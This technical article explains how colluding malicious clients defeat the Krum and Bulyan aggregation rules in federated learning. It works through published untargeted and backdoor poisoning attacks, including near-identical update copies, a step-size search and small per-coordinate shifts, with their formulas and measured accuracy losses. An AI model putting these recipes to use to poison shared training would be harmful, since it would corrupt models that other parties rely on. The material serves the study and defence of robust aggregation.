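# Colluding Byzantine attacks on Krum and Bulyan

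## How Krum and Bulyan choose among client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. The devices, called clients, train on their own data and send only the results to a central server, which coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos and messages that would improve a model are often ones people would rather not upload.

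Because the clients' data is private, the server cannot check whether a client did the training honestly. Krum (2017) and Bulyan (2018) are two rules for combining the results when some clients may be hostile. Both assume that honest results lie close to one another. An attacker who controls several clients can exploit this assumption by making their results lie even closer together than the honest ones.

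### One round of training, and why averaging fails

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to all clients or a random selection of them. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns a client update, a vector of d numbers. The update holds either the new model parameters or a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server then combines all n client updates into one, using a function called an aggregation rule, and uses the result to change the model. If the updates are gradients, it moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that Krum and Bulyan work the same way whether clients send parameters or gradients.

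McMahan and colleagues aggregated client updates by averaging them, with more weight for clients that hold more data. They put clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one such client can make the unweighted average of n updates equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. For example, if 50 honest updates average 1 in some coordinate and the attacker wants the overall average to be −1, its single client sends 51 × (−1) − 50 = −101. The same approach works against any weighted sum in which every weight is nonzero. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client was the attacker.

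However, a value of −101 stands out among fifty values near 1, so comparing the updates with one another is appealing.

### The attacker

A Byzantine client may send anything, through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing. The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets among the causes. Colluding clients are Byzantine clients controlled by one attacker, who chooses their updates jointly. The attacker may have broken into real devices or, as Fang and colleagues note, registered fake ones. Of the n clients, f are malicious, and every defence of this kind assumes that they are a minority.

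Attackers want either to lower the model's accuracy in general, which is called an untargeted attack, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor leaves general accuracy mostly intact and makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chose, such as one person's face or any image with a bright square in the corner. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, find untargeted attacks not very interesting because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will notice. Fang and colleagues reply that a firm might want to ruin a competitor's system.

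Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker with full knowledge sees every client's update before choosing its own, while one with partial knowledge sees only the updates of the clients it controls. Fang and colleagues regard full knowledge as rare in practice and use it to estimate the most damage an attack could do. Defence designers assume it for the same reason. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), which introduced Bulyan, assumes an adversary that can read everything on every machine but can only submit f updates. It cannot alter the server, impersonate other clients or delay their messages. *ProDiGy* (2025), a recent defence, still assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and all honest updates.

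The difference between the two levels of knowledge can be small. If the clients' data are i.i.d. (independent draws from the same distribution), the updates that the attacker's own clients compute honestly are a representative sample of the other clients' updates. Baruch and colleagues use this sample to estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients are enough to defeat a rule that keeps the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The sum of squared distances to a set of points is smallest at their average, so this rule keeps the update nearest the average of all updates. The attacker has all but one of its clients send decoys far from the honest updates, which pulls the average away from them. The last malicious client sends exactly that displaced average, so the rule selects it.

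For example, suppose n = 51 and f = 12, and the 39 honest updates lie near 0 on a line. Eleven of the attacker's clients send decoys at 1,000, and the twelfth sends 220, which is the average of all 51 updates, including its own. The squared distances from that update to all the others add up to about 8.6 million, compared with about 11 million for an honest update, so the server selects it. By moving the decoys farther out, the attacker can place the selected update as far from the honest ones as it likes.

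This layout depends on squaring the distances. With plain distances it fails, because the planted update's distances total 17,160 and an honest update's total 11,220. Blanchard and colleagues refer to plain distances when they first mention the weakness in their introduction, but the argument that follows uses squared distances.

Krum's remedy is to ignore whatever is far away. For each update Vᵢ the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and computes the Krum score:

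score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours Vⱼ of Vᵢ.

The server outputs the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, each update's score is based on its 37 nearest neighbours. An honest update has 38 other honest updates close to it, so its 37 nearest neighbours all lie near 0 and its score is close to zero. The planted update at 220 is about 220 away from each of the 37 honest updates counted in its score, which comes to about 1.8 million (37 × 220²). The decoys no longer help the planted update, because they are too far from every other update to be counted in a score low enough to be selected.

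Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other updates out of the score. At most f of those can be malicious, so at least one is honest. Any malicious update among an honest update's neighbours is therefore no farther away than some honest update, and it cannot raise the honest update's score beyond what differences between honest updates would explain. A malicious update can still win, but only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update. Blanchard and colleagues use this condition to bound the winning malicious update's distance from the true gradient in terms of distances between honest updates alone.

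Krum's proof requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so with 51 clients it allows up to 24 malicious ones. The winner's neighbours must include some honest updates, because otherwise nothing keeps the winner close to the honest region. Blanchard and colleagues put the number of honest neighbours at n − 2f − 2 or more, and this quantity appears in the denominator of the bound. Later papers often count one more neighbour. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) has a version that leaves out the f farthest updates instead of f + 1, which extends the tolerance to any f below n/2.

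Krum also needs less computation than the alternatives, because it uses only the distances between pairs of updates. A server could instead examine every group of n − f updates and keep the most tightly clustered one, but El Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that with 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, a single round would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, which wastes the work of honest clients. In the Multi-Krum variant, the server averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, and they offer what they call the first proof that it is robust. That claim needs some qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related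 property for Multi-Krum with one extra neighbour.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues built Bulyan on top of Krum because an update can be close to the others in overall distance and still be badly wrong in a single coordinate. Bulyan works in two stages:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner into a selection set, and runs Krum again on what remains, until the set holds θ = n − 2f updates.
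2. For each coordinate separately, the server finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the β = θ − 2f values nearest to it.

After the second stage, the output's first coordinate may come from three clients and its second from three others, so the server generally uses a vector that no client sent.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, a much stricter condition than Krum's. Baruch and colleagues ran their experiments at this limit, with n = 51 and f = 12. This gives θ = 27 and β = 3, so the server selects 27 of the 51 updates, then averages three values in each coordinate and drops the other 24. Even if all 12 malicious updates are selected, the other 15 are honest. The median has 13 values on either side, and 12 malicious clients cannot supply all 13, so honest values always lie on both sides of it.

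El Mhamdi and colleagues also say that the condition leaves at least 2f + 3 updates for every use of Krum, which is slightly off. Before the last pick, the server has removed θ − 1 updates, so only 2f + 1 remain. In the example, that is 25 updates, but Krum's condition requires 27. Blanchard and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't cover the last two of the 27 picks. Baruch and colleagues make the weaker claim that more than 2f updates remain each time, which is correct.

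Fang and colleagues call Bulyan unscalable because it runs Krum many times in each round. El Mhamdi and colleagues had already argued that the distances between updates do not change from one pick to the next, so the server can compute them once, and the total computation stays of the same order as for Krum.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal property behind both rules is (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced along with Krum. Suppose the honest updates are i.i.d. gradient estimates whose expected value is the true gradient g, and up to f further updates are arbitrary and may depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule with output F is (α, f)-resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if

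⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0,

and if, in addition, the second, third and fourth moments of F's length stay within bounds set by the moments of an honest update. In words, the expected output points roughly along the true gradient, and the output does not fluctuate wildly. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Bulyan inherits the property from the rule it runs in its first stage.

Krum has this property only when honest clients' updates are close enough together. Let s be the honest spread, the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean (s² is the variance summed over all d coordinates). Blanchard and colleagues require η · s < ‖g‖, where η depends on n and f, and ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. For n = 51 and f = 12 their formula gives η ≈ 23.5, so the true gradient has to be more than 23 times as long as the honest spread, which is hard to achieve. Clients can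 reduce s by averaging over more training examples, but if the error in the gradient from one example is typically as large as the true gradient, each client needs over 550 examples per update. As training nears any flat point, the gradient also shrinks towards zero, while the noise generally does not.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient tends to zero with probability one if the agreement condition holds everywhere, the step sizes shrink suitably and the loss is smooth. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) extends the result to other rules that have the resilience property. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their result more modestly, as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than η · s, a landscape they call "almost flat".

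A convex loss is flat only where it is lowest, but the loss of a neural network is not convex and can also be flat where the model is useless. El Mhamdi and colleagues based their case against Krum on this difference and did not dispute its convergence proof. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, 27 of 57 clients attacked only during the first 50 epochs, and the model trained with Krum was still stuck in an ineffective state 950 epochs later.

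The other difficulty is the i.i.d. assumption, because McMahan and colleagues treat non-i.i.d. data as a defining feature of federated learning. A later criterion, (f, κ)-robustness, does not need this assumption. It requires that in every round, whatever the attacker sends, the squared distance from the output to the honest mean be at most κ · s², where s is the spread of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* gives κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for its version of Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues later lowered this value slightly. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, either value keeps the output within about 3s of the honest mean. When clients hold very different data, s is large, so the bound still allows the attacker to move the output far from the honest mean.

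## How near-identical updates win Krum's selection

Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so an attacker who controls several clients can give a malicious update close neighbours by sending it from all of them. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) illustrates this with nine clients and a single coordinate. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22. Three malicious clients all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, each update's Krum score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours.

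The four nearest neighbours of a malicious update are the two other copies, at distance zero, and the honest updates at 0 and 0.02. Its score is 0 + 0 + 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.02² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.0304, for the update at 0, whose nearest neighbours are the update at 0.02 and the three copies. Krum therefore returns −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average. The honest update closest to that average, 0.26, scores 0.144, about six times the malicious score.

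The attack works here because the three values are identical. If the malicious clients sent −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 instead, their lowest score would be 0.0744, and Krum would select the honest update at 0, which would score 0.07.

Xie and colleagues argue that bounding the output's distance from the honest mean gives little protection once the true gradient is short, because even a small displacement can then reverse the output's direction. They do not dispute the proofs behind Krum. Blanchard and colleagues' proof covers the output's direction only while the gradient is long compared with the spread of the honest updates.

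### How far the copies can stray

The following estimate of how far the copies can lie from the honest mean is an idealised calculation, not a published result. Each of the f identical updates has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. Krum scores an update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so only n − 2f − 1 honest updates enter a copy's score.

Suppose the honest updates scatter evenly around their mean in a space of many dimensions, each at distance s. The deviations of any two of them are then nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the two updates is about 2s². If the attacker displaces its copies from the mean by δ, their squared distance from each honest update is about s² + δ². Once δ exceeds s, an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest, and the copies win if

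(n − 2f − 1)(s² + δ²) < (n − f − 2) · 2s²,

which simplifies to

δ² < s² · (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

For a lone attacker (f = 1), the fraction equals 1, so the limit is s. Even a single malicious client can submit an update some distance from the mean of the honest updates, because no honest update lies at that mean. Any update less than s from the mean is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

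The limit rises as more clients collude, slowly at first and then steeply. With n = 100 and f = 20, the copies can lie up to 1.28s from the mean. With n = 57 and f = 27, the values El Mhamdi and colleagues tested, the limit is 5.2s. There, 26 of the 28 neighbours in a copy's score are other copies, so the copy needs to be near only two honest updates.

Published worst-case bounds grow similarly. Bareilles and colleagues prove a bound with κ = (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), which keeps the output within 2.8s of the honest mean when 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and within 7.6s when 27 of 57 are. The idealised copies therefore move the output about half to two thirds as far as the bound allows.

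The copies can reverse the direction of training only if their displacement is longer than the true gradient. With n = 51 and f = 12, the idealised limit on the displacement is 1.36s, so the gradient must be shorter than that. Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires a gradient longer than 23s, which is far stricter than this particular attack calls for.

Real updates rarely scatter so evenly, and unevenness loosens the limit because only the nearest honest updates enter a copy's score. In the example with nine clients, s is about 0.18 and the formula gives a limit of 1.73s, almost exactly the distance of the copies at −0.1 from the mean. But the copies could move to −0.21, or 2.3s from the mean, and still win with a score of 0.097 against 0.106 for the best honest update. This is possible because the only honest updates that enter a copy's score, those at 0 and 0.02, lie close together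 on that side.

Xie and colleagues also prove a result for many dimensions. They take the tightest case that Krum allows, n = 2f + 3, and have every malicious client send the honest average multiplied by −r, where r is a small positive number. Krum selects this reversed update if no honest update is farther from the honest average than the average's length, no two honest updates are closer together than r times that length, and there are enough honest clients (more than 884 when r = 0.1).

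In practice far fewer are enough. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious. Krum failed when r was small, and even at r = 1. When r was large enough, Krum rejected the malicious updates and training succeeded. This explains why Blanchard and colleagues had found Krum robust against a similar attack. Their attacker greatly scaled up the reversed gradient, which put it far from every honest update.

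### Searching for the largest step that still wins

Fang and colleagues developed an untargeted attack that searches for a large displacement in every round. The clients send model parameters, and the attacker knows the aggregation rule. With full knowledge, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker works out whether each parameter of the global model would rise or fall in this round without an attack, and records the answers as a vector z of +1s and −1s.
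2. It constructs a malicious model w − λz, where w is the current global model and λ is the size of the step. Every parameter thus moves by λ in the wrong direction.
3. It sets λ to an upper bound and simulates Krum with f copies of the malicious model. If Krum selects an honest model, the attacker halves λ and tries again, until a copy wins or λ falls below 0.00001.
4. One client sends the malicious model, and the other f − 1 send random variations of it within a distance ε, because the server could easily detect exact duplicates.

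The upper bound uses the same count of neighbours as the calculation above. Let A be the lowest Krum score among the honest models when only honest neighbours count, and let B be the distance from the current global model to the farthest honest model. A winning malicious model must satisfy

λ√d ≤ √(A/(n − 2f − 1)) + B.

The left side is the malicious model's distance from the current global model, since each of the d parameters moves by λ. The square root on the right limits the malicious model's distance from the nearest honest model. If it were any farther away, its n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours alone would raise its score above A.

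Fang and colleagues call step 3 a binary search, but the attacker only halves the step size λ and never increases it. The final λ may therefore be only slightly more than half the largest value that would have won. They also acknowledge that restricting the malicious model to the form w − λz may weaken the attack, so their results do not show the worst that colluding clients can do.

An attacker with partial knowledge first trains its own f clients honestly and uses the resulting models as a substitute for the other clients' models. It averages these f models and compares the average with the current global model to estimate z. It then looks for a step at which Krum would select the malicious model from a pool of that model and the f honestly trained ones. If no step works, it adds copies of the malicious model to the pool, one at a time, until Krum selects one. As before, it then sends one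 malicious model and f − 1 close variations.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and averaged the results over 50 trials. They set ε to 0.01. To make the data non-i.i.d., they divided the clients into as many groups as there were classes and assigned each training example to its class's group with probability 0.5. With ten classes, a probability of 0.1 would spread the examples evenly across the groups.

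The same tests were also run on trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The table shows the share of test examples that the trained models misclassified. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and CH-MNIST images of tissue from cancer patients.

| Model and data | Krum, no attack | Krum, partial knowledge | Krum, full knowledge | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, partial knowledge | Trimmed mean, full knowledge |
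|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Neural network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Neural network, CH-MNIST | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neural network, Breast Cancer | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the model trained with Krum was no better than random guessing, which gives an error of 0.90 with ten classes. The attack did nearly as much damage with partial knowledge as with full knowledge, which supports the view that an attacker can learn enough from its own clients. It did much less damage on the Breast Cancer data, which has two classes and only 30 features per patient. Fang and colleagues suggest that the number of features may affect the error rates.

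They tested trimmed mean with a different attack, so each rule faced one designed for it. Trimmed mean still did much better than Krum on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though not on CH-MNIST. They suggest that Krum does worse because it adopts one client's model whole, so no honest updates dilute a malicious model once Krum selects it.

Other results from the same experiments indicate that coordination caused the damage. For the MNIST network, the error under Krum stayed at 0.10 when malicious clients sent random models resembling the honest ones or trained on mislabeled data. The attack tailored to trimmed mean also had no effect on Krum. In its partial-knowledge version, each malicious client sends random values three to four standard deviations from the mean, so the malicious updates are neither close to the honest ones nor nearly identical to one another. In that test, the error of logistic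 regression under Krum stayed at 0.14, while the attack tailored to Krum raised it to 0.70. The Krum attack raised the error under trimmed mean only from 0.12 to 0.15.

The attack worked over a wide range of values of ε, the distance between the malicious models, but as expected, it did more damage when ε was smaller. When Fang and colleagues made the clients' data more non-i.i.d., Krum's error under attack fluctuated instead of rising steadily. This was less expected, because the displacement limit grows with s, so more varied honest models should give the attacker more room. Fang and colleagues make a similar argument.

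Keeping an earlier version of the model would not have helped much either. When the server chose the global model with the lowest test error from the whole run, the MNIST network's error under Krum was still 0.69 when the attacker had partial knowledge.

### Planting a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor has less reason to move far from the honest mean. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had already noticed that Krum makes backdoor attacks easier than averaging does. Averaging dilutes the attacker's update with honest ones, so the attacker has to exaggerate it. Under Krum, the attacker only needs to train a backdoored model that stays close to the current global model and send it from every client it controls. As training converges, honest models scatter widely around the current global model, so a model near the centre has a low score.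 In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, controlling a tiny fraction of them gave the attacker a high probability of selection.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a search like that of Fang and colleagues. The attacker, who has full knowledge, first trains its clients on backdoored data and replaces each of their updates with their average, so f − 1 distances in each malicious score are zero. If Krum would still select an honest update, the attacker moves the copies along a straight line towards the honest mean. It uses up to ten rounds of bisection, lengthening or shortening the step, to find the point on that line closest to the original backdoored update that Krum would select.

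The CIFAR-10 experiment used 20 clients, with results averaged over three runs. With eight malicious clients, the final model misclassified 99.98% of images containing the backdoor's trigger and correctly classified 79.90% of ordinary images. With only one malicious client, the misclassification rate for trigger images was still 97.34%, compared with 99.62% when the server used no defence. One malicious client was also enough for the attack to succeed on MNIST and on a non-i.i.d. version of CIFAR-10.

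A single client has no copies to support it, so in this test collusion made the attack easier but wasn't necessary. The idealised calculation gives a lone attacker a limit of s, which is apparently enough for a backdoor. With eight of the 20 clients, the limit would be 2.4s. The higher limit matters more for untargeted attacks, which have to work against the true gradient.

Fenaux and colleagues let their attacker see every honest update. Krum-Proxy, the attack Subramanian, Khan and Islam present in *Bypassing Krum* (2026), works without this access. It estimates where honest updates will lie by training six clean models on the malicious clients' own data, with varying learning rates and amounts of training, to produce six reference updates. Each malicious client first learns the backdoor, then continues training with added penalties if its update is far from the nearest reference, has an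 unusual length, or strays from a blend of the two references with the lowest Krum scores. If the resulting update is still too far from the best reference, the attacker moves it closer. The malicious updates end up similar because all the malicious clients aim for the same region.

In each round of the test, the server picked ten of 100 clients, including three malicious ones. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 with Krum, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 91.79%. An older attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed to evade detection worked on 75.99% and lowered ordinary accuracy much more, to 71.31%. Under Multi-Krum, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

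Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds, up from 9 in the comparison run. Three of every ten updates were malicious, so random selection would have picked one in about 30 rounds. Krum therefore gave no protection beyond chance, though it still selected honest updates in most rounds. The attack succeeded because the selected update replaces the entire global model and the backdoor persisted through later rounds in which Krum selected honest updates.

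One malicious client per round again did almost as well as three, with a success rate of 98.17%. Variety in the reference updates mattered more than the penalty that imitates Krum's score. When Subramanian and colleagues removed that penalty, the success rate averaged over all rounds fell only from 88% to 86%, although ordinary accuracy became much less stable. When they used one reference update instead of six, the average success rate fell to 76%.

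They also note that the attack can fail when honest updates cluster tightly, because even a small deviation may then stop Krum from selecting a malicious update. The displacement limit implies the same, since it is proportional to s.

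## How colluders pass both stages of Bulyan

Krum limits how far colluding clients can move their copies from the honest mean, but not in which direction. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan against an attacker who puts the whole displacement on a single coordinate. Bulyan stops that attack but does much less against an attacker who spreads a similar displacement over every coordinate.

### One large error in one coordinate

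In the attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe, the attacker waits for the honest updates, averages them and adds a number γ to one coordinate of the average. It estimates the largest γ at which the server would still select the resulting vector, and all f malicious clients send that vector. An attacker without full knowledge can instead compute its own honest gradient estimate and add γ to that.

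The attack works because the Euclidean distance between two updates can be the same whether they differ greatly in one coordinate or slightly in many. Two updates with 10,000 coordinates are a distance of 1 apart if they differ by 0.01 in every coordinate, or if they differ by 1 in a single coordinate and agree in the rest. Honest clients train on different examples, so their updates differ slightly in almost every coordinate, which adds up to a large distance when there are many coordinates. A malicious update can match the honest mean in all but one coordinate and differ from it by that whole distance in the remaining one.

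If every coordinate varies equally, its standard deviation is s/√d. A displacement of s in a single coordinate is then √d standard deviations, so the attacker can move a coordinate by more standard deviations in a larger model. Under Krum, collusion can raise this limit further. When n = 2f + 3, the smallest n Krum allows for a given f, identical copies can be displaced by up to √f · s, or √(f·d) standard deviations in one coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues find the same growth and attribute the √f to the copies being identical, which lowers their Krum scores. In their MNIST test, with 27 malicious clients and about 80,000 parameters, the limit would be roughly 1,470 standard deviations.

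In the test with 30 honest clients, 50 epochs of attack left the model trained with Krum ineffective at epoch 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 malicious clients, the attack lasted for the whole run, and Krum's accuracy was down 33% at epoch 1,000. The slow rule that searches for the tightest group of n − f updates kept its accuracy in a smaller test with six honest and five malicious clients, but it also failed when El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5. They write that a single malicious client can ruin a model trained with any of these rules. The limit of √d standard deviations for a lone attacker makes this plausible, but none of their tests used fewer than five malicious clients.

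In tests with 30 honest and nine malicious clients, the most Bulyan allows for n = 39, Bulyan did as well on both datasets as averaging the honest updates alone. On MNIST, Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1. At a rate of 0.2, Krum withstood the attack, but the model learned more slowly.

Bulyan's second stage, which works on each coordinate separately, accounts for the difference. With these numbers, the first stage selects 21 updates and the second averages the three values nearest the median. If all nine copies are selected, the other 12 updates are honest. The copies' values in the attacked coordinate lie far above the honest ones, so the median, the 11th value from the bottom, is the second-highest honest value, and the three values averaged are all honest. The copies therefore push the output towards the top of the honest range but not beyond it.

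### What the bound on each coordinate allows

El Mhamdi and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. If σ is an upper bound on the honest spread s, each coordinate of Bulyan's output differs in expectation from the same coordinate of any honest update by an amount of order σ/√d.

The proof starts from the fact that every value Bulyan averages lies between two honest values, so its distance from any given honest value is at most the distance between some pair of honest values. Whole honest updates are a distance of order σ apart, and the proof divides this by √d to get the distance in one coordinate. This division is valid if the variance is spread evenly over the coordinates. If a few coordinates carry most of the variance, honest clients differ there by much more than σ/√d, and the attacker has correspondingly more room to shift those coordinates.

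Bulyan limits an attack on one coordinate far more tightly than Krum does. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, and a model of a million parameters, Krum's idealised limit of 1.36s would let the copies be 1,360 standard deviations from the mean in that coordinate. Bulyan keeps the output within the range of the honest values, which is one or two standard deviations.

But the theorem bounds each coordinate separately. If an attacker shifts all d of them by σ/√d, the shifts add up to a vector of length √(d · σ²/d) = σ. This length equals the bound on the honest spread and does not contradict the theorem. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) compares the rules by the error of the whole vector. For Bulyan it lists an error of order √d times the standard deviation of one coordinate, which is s in different notation. Its figure for Krum is n times as large, so Bulyan's guarantee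 is better, but it still gets weaker as models grow.

El Mhamdi and colleagues had themselves described an attack that changes every coordinate at once. They aimed it at rules that measure the distance between two updates as their largest difference in any one coordinate, because under such rules changing every coordinate adds almost no distance compared with changing one. On MNIST, the attack ruined the models trained with all three rules they tried.

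### A small error in every coordinate

Baruch and colleagues apply the idea to Bulyan. All colluding clients send the honest mean plus z standard deviations in every coordinate. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from its own clients. The attack ignores the gradient and pushes every parameter upwards in every round, so the pushes add up, whereas honest noise tends to cancel out.

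Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the copies will be the median of all the values in a coordinate. This takes a majority of ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ clients. The attacker has f of them, so it needs

q = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest clients whose values happen to lie even farther out than the copies. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The attacker takes the largest z for which

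Φ(z) < (n − q)/n.

For n = 50 and f = 24, the attacker needs two honest clients. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This formula is too generous to the attacker, because it counts all 50 clients as possible recruits when only 26 are honest. At z = 1.75, the chance that at least two of 26 normally distributed values lie beyond the copies is about 28%, not the "high probability" that Baruch and colleagues claim. The version they submitted to the NeurIPS conference seems to have corrected this. A reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' submission restated its condition as

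Φ(z) ≤ (n − f − q)/(n − f),

which counts honest clients only. In the example the fraction becomes 24/26, z falls to about 1.43, and the chance rises to about 60%.

### Through both stages

The experiments used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. With these numbers, Bulyan selects 27 updates and averages three values per coordinate. The results below are estimates of what happens to the copies. They come from the same idealised model as for Krum, in which honest updates scatter evenly around their mean, and are not published findings.

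A shift of z standard deviations in every coordinate has length z · s. If z is below 1, a copy is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

Bulyan removes each vector that Krum selects before it runs Krum again. The first copy selected has 11 others at distance zero to lower its score, but the twelfth has none left. Krum still selects the twelfth when z is below 1, so the first 12 picks are all copies and the other 15 are honest. Above z = 1, Krum starts to pass over the last copies. If the server resets the number of neighbours before each pick, Krum selects ten copies at z = 1.1 and seven at z = 1.5.

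Twelve copies make up 44% of the 27 selected updates, and Baruch and colleagues say the share can reach 48%. In each coordinate, the median is the 14th-lowest value. If at least two of the 15 honest values lie above the copies, at most 13 lie below, so the median is a copy. Because the copies are all equal, the three values nearest the median are also copies, and the output in that coordinate is exactly the value the attacker sent. If the honest values are normally distributed, this happens with a probability of 71% at z = 1. With all 12 copies selected, the probability would still be 62% at z = 1.1. In the remaining coordinates, the median is the second-highest honest value, so the output is still too high.

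The first stage therefore sets the tighter limit, and it lets the attacker move the output by nearly s, compared with 1.36s under Krum with the same clients. For a model with a million parameters, Bulyan reduces how far the attacker can move any one coordinate about a thousandfold, but it reduces how far they can move the output overall by only about a quarter.

None of this refutes the proofs, which assume a true gradient many times longer than s. In the abstract of the published version, Baruch and colleagues say that the attack exploits high variance between the clients' gradients. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) likewise attributes the vulnerability to variance bounds that do not hold. One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. That is a fair comment on the theorems,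 but Baruch and colleagues used the same network architectures with which El Mhamdi and colleagues had tested Bulyan, so the hypothesis apparently fails in ordinary conditions.

### Measured damage

Baruch and colleagues first applied the shift to all the clients, with no defence, to find out how large it must be to do harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% at z = 0.5, to 20.9% at z = 1 and to 17.5% at z = 1.5. Accuracy on MNIST fell less, from 96.1% to 77.8% at z = 1.5. Baruch and colleagues suggest that clients agree more closely on an easy task, which leaves less room for the attack.

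They then ran the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and z = 1. The table gives these results and those of a backdoor test, described below, with 12 malicious clients out of 51. The accuracy drops must be relative to the original 59.6%, since a fall of 66 percentage points would be impossible.

| Aggregation rule | Untargeted attack: drop in accuracy | Backdoor: success on marked images | Backdoor: accuracy on ordinary images |
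|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |

Krum's drop in accuracy is almost the same as the drop when every client shifted its update by one standard deviation, as one would expect if Krum selected a copy in nearly every round. Krum was also the most sensitive to small numbers of attackers, losing 33% of its accuracy when only 5% of clients were malicious. Bulyan's drop corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation by every client. Bulyan may have done better than Krum because the attacker had only about ten clients in this test, which by the calculation above is too few to control the median in most coordinates.

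Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum and Bulyan discard most of the honest updates that would have diluted the colluders' copies. But the server can hardly go back to averaging, because a single client that sends an enormous update can take control of the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses could assign one client to this older attack and use the rest for the small-shift attack.

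On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and z = 1.5, Krum again did worst and Bulyan did worse than trimmed mean. In the idealised model, only seven copies would pass Bulyan's first stage at this z, so the damage suggests that real updates scatter less evenly than the model assumes, or that a smaller shift is enough to do harm.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack independently and found it the most damaging of those they tried against Bulyan on all four of their datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, nine malicious clients among 41 cut Bulyan's accuracy from 94.5% to 15.5%. The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where four malicious clients among 20 lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 75.6%, and on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 96.9% to 94.1%. Chang and colleagues print the original formula for z, which gives about 0.5 for the SVHN test and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. If they followed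 it, their attacker used less than half the shift that Baruch and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which may account for part of the difference.

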